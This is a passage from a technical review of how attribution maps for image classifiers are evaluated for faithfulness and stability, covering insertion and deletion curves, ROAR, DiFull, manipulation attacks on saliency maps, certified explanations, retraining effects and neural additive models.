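If the tester keeps only k pixels of an image, an additive model's output is its baseline output plus the contributions of those k pixels. The k pixels with the largest contributions therefore give the highest output, and adding the pixel with the next largest contribution gives the best set of k + 1. A single ranking, by contribution, is thus best at every point of both the insertion and deletion curves.

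In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show that a weaker condition is enough for the insertion curve. If the best set of k pixels is always part of the best set of k + 1, the ranking with the largest area under the curve gives the best set of every size. They call this condition monotonicity and concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many real models.

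It fails for 2x₁ + 3x₂x₃ with three white pixels. The best single pixel is the first, with an output of 2, but the best pair is the second and third, with an output of 3. The ranking with the largest insertion area starts with the first pixel, so its top two pixels are not the best pair.

Redundant pixels cause a different problem. Let f = max(x₁, x₂) with both pixels white. Removing either pixel changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both possible rankings give the same curves. Adding a third, less important pixel, as in max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, makes the two tests disagree:

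| Ranking | Insertion curve | Area | Deletion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 1.4 | 1.13 | 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.6 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.27 | 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.8 |

The first ranking has the smallest possible deletion area, because the output falls only when both redundant pixels are gone. The second ranking has the largest possible insertion area, because either pixel alone is enough to raise the output. But the second ranking puts x₂ last, even though x₂ plays the same role in the model as x₁.

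### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n requires the scores of any n pixels to add up to the effect of removing them together, so it tests the size of the scores as well as their order. For max(x₁, x₂) with both inputs equal to 1 and removal setting an input to 0, Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, while Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1, so no map satisfies both. Ancona and colleagues explain that such failures occur because one number per pixel can't describe the effects of all combinations of pixels.

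Only additive models, such as linear ones, allow scores that satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. For deep networks, Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method comes. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels from an image and correlated the sums of the scores with the drops in output. They averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset and raised n to about 80% of the features. Occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, was best for very small sets, as its definition implies, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, they recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On one handwritten digit, removing pixels in Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods predicted poorly whether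 a pixel raised or lowered the output.

However, adding the same amount to every pixel's score leaves the correlation unchanged, because the total for every set of n pixels rises equally. A map could therefore do well on this test while attributing the output to pixels that never affect it.

### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that removing pixels produces images unlike those in the training data. The network's output may then fall because the removed pixels were important evidence, or because the network responds badly to images with many grey patches.

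Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was evidently still there, so the original network's drop in accuracy is weak evidence about which pixels were important.

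Their remedy is *RemOve And Retrain*, or ROAR. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better map should cause a larger drop in the new network's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps of many noisy copies of the image, did far better, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did not.

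Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that the maps explain. This difference matters in the artificial data they use to justify retraining. Each example has 16 features that share a random disturbance, and only four of them also contain information about the class. They ranked the 12 uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. When they removed features in this order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

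But their least-squares model generally gives weight to the uninformative features, because these help cancel the disturbance. Removing these suppressor variables therefore damages the original model. The retrained model can do without them, because the four informative features contain the signal and the disturbance in different proportions and can be combined to cancel the disturbance. ROAR thus measures how much irreplaceable information about the class the removed features contained, rather than how much the original model relied on them.

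Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map picks out a dog precisely, removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the retrained network may recognise the dog from its outline. Accuracy then stays high, so the precise map scores poorly.

Smooth maps also have an advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and found that smoothing alone made the result of its own method, InputIBA, as good as the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, an alternative that fills in removed pixels from their surroundings instead of retraining. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar.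 If the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours still contain most of the information, whereas following a smooth map removes whole patches. When CIFAR-10 pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, whose maps are typically grainy, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone.

### Tests with known irrelevant pixels

Another approach is to build a test in which certain pixels can't affect the class score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) does this with a test called DiFull. The test arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passes each one separately through the convolutional layers of VGG11 or ResNet-18, and gives each its own final classification step. The class score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution they receive for that score is an error. The bottom right photograph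 belongs to the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

The gradient-based methods gave almost all their positive scores to the correct photograph, as expected, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph leaves the classifier's score unchanged. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the same class, because it averages the gradients over the whole grid and so doesn't separate the two. RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and observes the output, gave noisy maps for about half of the grids. Its masks cover pixels from several photographs at once, so irrelevant pixels receive some of the attribution.

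Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't check the scores within the correct photograph. A map that coloured this photograph evenly would get full marks. In a second test, the network processed the whole grid at once, and the gradient-based maps placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. The scores outside it are not necessarily errors, because the other photographs could now affect the output. For example, two similar dogs in different corners may both raise the network's score for one breed.

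The second test also showed that comparisons between methods can be unfair. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to the same late layer, both methods located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, also in 2022, reached nearly the opposite ranking in *Do Explanations Explain?* They started from an image of random noise and optimised the pixels in two patches, keeping the weights of an ImageNet network fixed. The first patch raised the score of one class. The second raised the score of another class but was meant to leave the first class's score unchanged, whether or not the first patch was present. A good map for the first class should therefore give this "null" patch no credit.

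In another experiment, either of two patches was enough to produce the full output, as in max(x₁, x₂). Khakzar and colleagues consider equal credit for both patches desirable, and they measured the correlation between the two patches' credits across many images.

| Method | Credit for the null patch (0 is best) | Correlation for redundant patches (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | −0.680 |
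| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.310 |

Because Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, it assigned almost no attribution to the null patch, but it also highlighted only one of the two redundant patches. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both redundant patches, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against praising it for this, because it also highlighted the null patch.

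The result for Integrated Gradients does not contradict the proof that it has the dummy property. That property concerns pixels that never affect the output, but Khakzar and colleagues only compared outputs with the whole patch present and absent. Integrated Gradients also uses images in which the patch is half visible, and the patch may affect the score in those images. Individual pixels in the patch may also have effects that cancel out. Moreover, removing the whole patch did change the output, by about 7% on average. DiFull avoids these problems by cutting the connections through which pixels could affect the output, but this makes its networks artificial.

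### Optimising the curves directly

If a good map is one with good insertion and deletion curves, it seems natural to train a network to optimize those curves. Møller and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a method called Ra-NEM. A *masking network* takes the classifier's internal features as input and scores every pixel. The training procedure adds random noise to the scores, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest with black, a blurred copy or noise. The classifier then processes the resulting image, and training adjusts only the masking network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

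Keeping exactly k pixels is a hard cut-off with no useful gradient, so the procedure uses a smooth cut-off when it computes the gradient. It also draws k at random, which gives the correct area on average without computing the whole curve, which would have 50,176 points for a 224 × 224 image. Møller and colleagues derive a bound under which 185 random points are enough to estimate the area to within 0.1 with 95% probability, if the curve stays between 0 and 1. Training used only six points per image at each step.

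Masking networks were trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four classifiers and tested on 1,000 others. Faithfulness was measured as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
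| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM's lead on ConvNeXt over NEMt, an earlier masking network, is 0.095 in the paper's text but 0.028 in its results table. On VGG16, RISE and three other methods beat Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts the map in a single pass, while most of its competitors examine the classifier's output for each new image. The results also depended on what replaced the removed pixels. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM's faithfulness was 0.466 with black and 0.261 with a blurred copy, though it stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients both times.

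When training maximises a metric, a high value on that metric mainly shows that the training worked. The test photographs were new, so the masking network had not just memorised its answers, but the test used the same black and blurred replacements as the training. A masking network could learn to choose pixels whose outline against a black background looks like the class, even if the classifier uses other evidence in the full photograph.

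Møller and colleagues offer two further checks, but neither settles this. In one, they measured how much of the image they had to remove before ResNet-50 changed its prediction. It was 16.8% with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's, but they again replaced the removed pixels with black. Ra-NEM also passed the parameter randomisation test, from which they infer that its maps don't just outline the object. However, the masking network takes the classifier's internal features as input, so its maps would change after randomisation even if it had only learned to outline objects.

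In their definition of the deletion curve, deletion starts with the least important pixels, so both curves measure how well the remaining top pixels preserve the prediction. For max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, the best ranking by this measure puts one of the two redundant pixels last. A high score is therefore good evidence that the top pixels are enough for the prediction, but not that the others are unimportant. Møller and colleagues also note that the scores only rank the pixels and don't measure their effects.

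### Sufficient pixels

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, July 2026) makes this narrower aim explicit. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that is *sufficient*, meaning that the output stays nearly the same when the rest of the image changes. Sufficiency differs from local effect because a small change to a pixel may strongly affect the output even when the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

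SEAMS optimises a separate mask for each image, minimising the change in output plus a penalty for the size of the mask. It keeps the selected pixels and fills the rest with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The SEAMS paper also tests the masks with a different replacement method, ROAD, keeping only the top 10% of the pixels. The average probability of the class was 74.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method, DAVE, and 51.0% for Integrated Gradients. This is stronger evidence than a test with the replacement used during the search. But even in this test, a search of 50 steps oddly did better than one of 500 steps (79.6% against 73.1%), because the longer search produces a smaller mask and so ranks fewer of the pixels that make up the 10%.

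Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks from a small vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. They measured overlap as the area shared by two masks divided by the total area the two covered. For the class probability, overlap averaged 0.127 between the two architectures, compared with about 0.6 between repeated searches on the same architecture from different random starting points. The team concludes that the architectures rely on different evidence. The repeated searches support this, since random variation between searches would not explain so large a gap. But an overlap of only 0.6 shows that an image usually has more than one sufficient set, so pixels outside the mask may be as useful to the classifier as those inside it.

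### Localisation is a different quantity

Many studies still evaluate maps by comparing them with regions that people have marked. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (May 2026) tested whether larger classifiers give better maps by this standard. They used 11 classifiers with between 7 and 303 million parameters, five attribution methods and three datasets, and made 90 comparisons within families of similar networks. The largest network was significantly better in only 11 comparisons, there was no significant difference in 48, and smaller networks matched or beat the largest in the other 31.

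One of their measures takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there are in the marked region and reports the share that falls inside it. On average, a random map gets a result equal to the region's share of the image, which provides a useful comparison:

| Dataset | Region's share of the image | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of pets | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 |
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 |
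| X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 |

Many of the maps were therefore little better than random. For collapsed lungs, the classifiers still reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus suggest the classifiers may rely on something outside the region that doctors marked, but unfaithful maps could also produce the low overlap.

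## Stability: whether similar images get similar scores

Stability is easier to test than faithfulness because the tester only has to compare a method's maps with one another, while a faithfulness test needs some substitute for the correct map. The term covers several requirements. A map may have to stay nearly the same when some pixels change slightly, when engineers encode the pixel values differently and adjust the network to match, or when they retrain the network from a different random start.

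When the stability inequality ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ holds for small changes to the image, L is called a *Lipschitz constant* of the map φ. For gradient × input, the largest absolute weight is a Lipschitz constant on a linear model, but there is usually no Lipschitz constant on a ReLU network.

### Jumps at the borders of linear regions

A ReLU network's gradient stays constant inside a linear region but jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off. Take the one-pixel network

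f(x) = x + 4relu(x − 0.5)

whose slope is 1 up to a brightness of 0.5 and 5 above it. Raising the brightness from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the output only from 0.499 to 0.505, but the gradient goes from 1 to 5 and gradient × input from 0.499 to 2.505. A change of 2 in the map over a distance of 0.002 requires an L of about 1,000. Two images even closer to the border require a larger one, so no L is large enough.

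Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives 0.499 and 0.505 here, because the score of a single pixel changes by the same amount as the output. With two pixels, Integrated Gradients scores can also jump between similar images. The table compares two nearly identical images for the network max(x₁, x₂), which outputs 1.01 for both.

| Method | Map of (1.01, 1) | Map of (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
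| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) |
| Shapley value | (0.51, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.51) |

The two straight paths from the black baseline run on opposite sides of the kink at x₁ = x₂, so Integrated Gradients moves all the credit from one pixel to the other. The Shapley value also uses images in which one pixel is black, and the outputs for those images hardly change.

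### Changed maps, unchanged predictions

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly and changed every pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. They used an optimisation procedure to find the changes that would alter the attribution map most while keeping the predicted class. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the highest scores to a cloud above the truck. The attacks worked on the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, although the last was the hardest to manipulate.

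Ghorbani and colleagues also raised or lowered every value in the image by 8 at random, and less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Two unrelated rankings of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2%. The overall shape of the maps changed little, however, so random noise is a greater problem for reading individual pixel scores than for looking at the heatmap as a whole.

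A small change to an image can change its gradient map a lot, partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose the class score is g(w·x), where g is a curved function and w has length 1. The gradient is w times the slope of g at w·x. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 50,176 equal weights, that is 224ε, so an invisible change of 0.01 per pixel moves w·x by 2.24. In this small model, all the gradient entries scale by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking, and the prediction changes along with the map. In larger networks, the map can change without a matching change in the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues confirmed on 1,000 small photographs that the directions that change the map most differ from those that change the prediction most.

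Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced maps of their own choosing. They searched for an altered image x̃ that minimises

‖φ(x̃) − target map‖² + γ · ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖²

where f stands for the network's outputs for all classes and γ sets how strictly these have to stay the same. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a photograph of a cat. In another case, the heatmap showed the words "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six methods on VGG-16, including Integrated Gradients and LRP with the z-plus rule, using 100 images per method. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

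The maps in these results may still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly gives the network's slopes both before and after the attack, and that the slopes are different. In the one-pixel example, a map faithful to local effects has to jump from 1 to 5. Faithfulness can't explain a jump in a map of removal effects, because the output of a ReLU network never jumps.

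### Smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks by *curvature*. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there. They prove a bound for networks that replace the ReLU with a rounded version, softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz)) / β:

‖n(x) − n(y)‖ ≤ β · C · d(x, y)

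Here n is the gradient scaled to length 1, C depends on the weights, and d is the length of the shortest path from x to y along the surface. The bound also requires the gradient to stay away from zero. A larger β brings softplus closer to the ReLU but weakens the bound. The bound can be large even for two very similar images, because they can be far apart along a curved surface.

To fix this, they leave the classifier unchanged but compute the map from a copy that uses softplus units with a small β. In f(x) = x + 4relu(x − 0.5), replacing relu with softplus at β = 10 changes the slope at 0.499 from 1 to 2.99 and the slope at 0.501 from 5 to 3.01. In their experiments, smoothing recovered the original map from manipulated images, and attacks designed for the smoothed maps were much less successful.

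The stable map describes the rounded copy, though, whose slopes differ from the classifier's. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a β of around 1. With this value, the slope in the example rises gradually from 2.5 for a black pixel to 3.5 for a white one, and the classifier has neither slope anywhere.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect. For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over suitable noise gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look alike. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 runs of the network, while softplus needs one. If the network's slopes are bounded, the exact average of the gradient over all Gaussian noise has a finite Lipschitz constant. In practice, software averages a finite number of copies, so the result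 still jumps when a copy crosses a border, but by less than a single copy's gradient does.

One can also change the network itself. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, is known to produce cleaner gradient maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation of this effect for two-layer ReLU networks. As the network and the training set grow and the alterations shrink, a close variant of adversarial training selects an optimal classifier with a small average gradient, measured in a way that favours gradients with many zeros. The theorem limits the size of the gradient but not how quickly it changes from one image to the next.

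### Bounds for methods that remove pixels

The Shapley value was stable for max(x₁, x₂), and Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that this holds generally. They assume that the class score itself has a Lipschitz constant L, as it does in every ReLU network. Take two images x and y, and remove the same pixels from both by setting them to the baseline. The altered images are no further apart than x and y, so their outputs differ by at most L · ‖x − y‖. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice as much. For a map of d pixels, this gives

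‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − y‖

The same bound holds for Occlusion. For RISE, which averages outputs instead of differences, the factor is √d.

Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' bound, this one covers unmodified deep ReLU networks, but it is loose. For a 224 × 224 image, the factor 2√d is 448, and the best known L for a deep network is usually far too high. Scoring 50 fixed patches instead of single pixels reduces the factor to about 14. Based on the bound, Lin and colleagues recommend training networks with a smaller L.

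The constant grows if the method fills in missing pixels to fit the visible ones, because a small change in a visible pixel then also changes what the method fills in. Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the missing pixels changes as the visible ones change. For two normally distributed pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives an M of about 5. If the output is a probability, B is 1 and the constant rises by about 10. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often this strongly correlated. For some kinds of data, no finite M exists.

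### Certificates for single pixels

A general bound covers all images and has to allow for the worst one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, instead certify individual pixels of a particular image. Their procedure works with any attribution method, since it only needs the finished maps:

1. Add random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every pixel value, and compute the map of the noisy image.
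2. Replace the scores with labels, 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the rest.
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets each label.
4. Certify a pixel as 1 or 0 if a statistical test shows that it gets this label with a probability above a threshold τ. Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee covers every change to the image of a length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability τ. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 · 0.674 = 0.10. The reason is that shifting the image only shifts the centre of the noise. In the worst case, a shift by R lowers the probability of a label from 75% to 50%, so a smaller shift cannot cost the label its majority. Because the procedure estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

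The proof shows that a certified pixel's label keeps its majority everywhere within the radius. This is slightly weaker than the statement by Anani and colleagues that the procedure gives the pixel the same label throughout the radius, because the procedure would abstain if a shift left the label's probability between 50% and 75%.

The radius of 0.10 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about a fifteenth of one grey level. The random changes of 8 grey levels in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment have a length of about 12, which is 120 times the radius.

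The certificate covers a pixel's majority label across noisy copies of the image, not its original score. Gradient × input can still jump from 0.499 to 2.505 at a pixel certified to be in the top half. The certificate also doesn't show that the classifier's prediction stays the same within the radius.

The team tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that two of the classifiers had recognised with high confidence. In maps of ResNet-18's input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The share was close to zero for the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, because noise kept changing the ranking of the pixels. In grids of four photographs, the certified top 10% of pixels for RISE, LRP and Occlusion lay almost entirely in the correct photograph.

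The plain gradient received many certificates when the team applied it to the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 instead, but its maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image and located the correct photograph no better than chance. Deleting the certified pixels still made the classifier's confidence drop sharply, probably because the grid of holes disrupted the network.

### A constant map is perfectly stable

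The grid pattern comes close to the extreme case of a method that returns the same map for every image and so has a Lipschitz constant of zero. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, February 2026) includes such a method. It defines reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between a map and the maps after small, ordinary changes. The constant method scored a perfect 1 in the test of change over time, but the features it ranked highest had almost no predictive value, with an R² of about zero. Gradient × input scored only 0.21 on the same test but had an R² of 0.87.

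For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18 and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the study reports a reliability of 0.992 under random noise and 0.812 when redundant features were added. The first figure seems to contradict Ghorbani and colleagues, but they used larger photographs and counted changes in the ranking, and they also found CIFAR-10 maps to be more stable. If Δ is an ordinary distance, the index also depends on the scale of the class scores. Dividing all the scores by 10 makes every distance between maps ten times smaller and can raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.91 without making the method more stable. The study's results for other kinds of data should be read with caution because they include a negative Δ for SHAP, which is impossible for a distance.

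Stability is therefore only worth having together with some form of faithfulness or usefulness, and the two can conflict.

### Stability versus recourse

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves such a conflict for recourse, where people change an input to get a better decision. In one example, a website rejects profile pictures with too little contrast, which its model measures as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. A user whose picture is rejected wants to know which parts to brighten or darken.

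They call a method *recourse sensitive* if its map points towards a suitable change whenever the user can make one. Formally, φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some input y that is good enough and that the user can reach. This requirement is weak, because the map can have any magnitude, can point in any suitable direction, and can be arbitrary if no reachable input is good enough. Their version of robustness is also weak, because it only requires the map to be continuous, without any particular L.

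The theorem has four premises:

- The user can move the input by at most a distance δ > 0. They may be free to change everything, only a limited number of features, or only certain directions.
- The user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- There is an output with which the user would be dissatisfied, and another that would satisfy them if they could move to it.
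- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ along which the user may move.

Under these premises, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose the user can move x by up to 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving left by 1 changes the output by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25. Moving right by 1 is enough if x is at least −0.25. The score must be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. A continuous score must then be zero somewhere in between, where either direction would work but the score indicates neither. SmoothGrad's score for this model is 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

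The premises are mild, but the conclusion is only that such a model exists. Both properties are possible for a linear classifier. Fokkema and colleagues extend this to every continuous classifier whose accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. If the user's changes are unrestricted, subtracting x from the nearest accepted input then gives a continuous and recourse-sensitive map. The profile check does not meet the convexity condition, because it accepts very dark and very light backgrounds but rejects some in between. For a rejected picture in which the person and the background were equally bright, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero.

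The paper also describes Integrated Gradients as always continuous. That is true for models with continuous gradients but not for ReLU networks, where max(x₁, x₂) is a counterexample.

The conflict arises only when people use an attribution map to decide how to change the image. Occlusion can give an exact and stable answer to anyone who wants to know the effect of removing each pixel. For recourse, Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning the set of all suitable directions, because a set can change gradually where a single direction has to change abruptly.

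### Shifts that the network compensates for

Some changes to the pixel values make no difference to the classifier at all. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same list of numbers m to every image and correct for it in the network's first layer. A unit there computes w·x + b, so changing its bias to b − w·m gives

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

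All later activations, the output and the gradient stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues require the attribution map to stay the same too, and call this requirement *input invariance*.

Gradient × input fails the requirement even for a linear model. For the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and the image (1, 0.5), the pixel scores are (3, −1). If black is encoded as −1 and white as 0, instead of 0 and 1, the image becomes (0, −0.5) and the model that gives the same output is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2. The class score is still 3, but the pixel scores change from (3, −1) to (0, 1).

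In a test on handwritten digits with these two encodings, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Gradient × input failed, as did a version of LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline, because black changed from 0 to −1 along with the images. Kindermans and colleagues then made it fail again by adding a checkerboard pattern to the images, which appeared in the heatmaps. They also constructed a shift to make the gradient × input heatmap of a digit look like a drawing of a cat. SmoothGrad did not fix the failures, because it behaves like the method it averages.

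For Integrated Gradients, the problem disappears if the user also adds m to the baseline, because the differences between image and baseline and the gradients along the path then stay the same. The test is therefore an objection to using a baseline of zero without considering what zero represents, and gradient × input always uses a baseline of zero.

### Retraining

Training a network twice usually gives two networks with similar accuracy but different weights. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) measures how much their attribution maps differ. They divide the training images into several parts, train one network without each part, and compare two networks' maps for an image that only one of them saw in training. The maps should be similar if both networks classify the image correctly and different if only one does. The second requirement excludes constant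 maps. Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 did better on both measures than ordinary networks, with similar accuracy.

Sengupta and colleagues report a reliability of 0.987 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 across successive stages of training. Networks trained from different random starts can differ much more.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that rankings of correlated features can't always survive retraining. Their May 2026 result concerns the *global* importance of a feature, for instance its average absolute Shapley value over a whole dataset. They define three properties of a ranking:

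- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j is more important in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for all models that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. For example, if two pixels are always equal in the data, a model that outputs the first pixel's value and a model that outputs the second's make identical predictions on that data. A complete ranking must place one pixel above the other, and a stable ranking must be the same for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

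The proof is short because its definition of stability is strict. If two networks rely on different pixels, a faithful ranking should differ between them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%. On a breast cancer dataset, two correlated features swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. They recommend averaging the importances over at least 25 models and reporting ties, which gives up completeness.

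The strong correlation between neighbouring pixels is not enough to show that the theorem applies to every photograph. The short proof carries over from global importance to the map of a single image if two networks rank the same two pixels in opposite orders for that image, but this condition is harder to prove. Caraker and colleagues derive opposite orders from symmetry, assuming that swapping the two features changes neither the data distribution nor the set of possible models. In photographs, swapping two neighbouring pixels does change the distribution, because each pixel more closely resembles the pixels on its own side. The set of possible models may change too, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every location, and there may be no network of the same design that treats just those two pixels the other way round. For neural networks in general, Caraker and colleagues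 claim the impossibility only if training makes one feature in each group dominant.

Opposite orders probably occur often anyway, but a viewer loses very little when two neighbouring pixels are tied. Ties matter more between larger parts of an image that contain the same evidence, such as a dog's two ears. If one network relies on the left ear and another on the right, averaging their maps would hide which ear each network uses.

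Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests another way to make maps agree. If the outputs of two networks never differ by more than ε, their Shapley values for any pixel differ by at most 2ε. With a fixed baseline, the networks must also agree on images with removed pixels. The models x₁ and x₂ don't, since their outputs for (1, 0) are 1 and 0. If the method instead fills in removed pixels to match the visible ones, the networks only need to agree on realistic images. Both models then get the same map, but as in the earlier example of f(x) = x₁, half of the credit goes to a pixel that the model never uses.

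## Networks designed so that the proofs apply

The proofs for linear and additive models do not apply to ordinary deep networks, because pixels interact in them. Restricting the network before training can make some of the proofs hold for the trained classifier.

### One small network per input

A *neural additive model* is an additive model whose one-input functions are small neural networks. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) train these networks together and sum their outputs and a constant. All the proofs for additive models apply, so for a fixed baseline the scores are unique and predict the effect of removing any set of inputs. The team also shifts each function to average zero over the training data, so its value at an input is that input's score, with the training examples as baselines.

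The restriction lowers accuracy only slightly on some tabular datasets. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive model had an AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted network. In predicting Californian house prices, its error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's (0.562 against 0.492), perhaps because the value of a location depends on latitude and longitude together.

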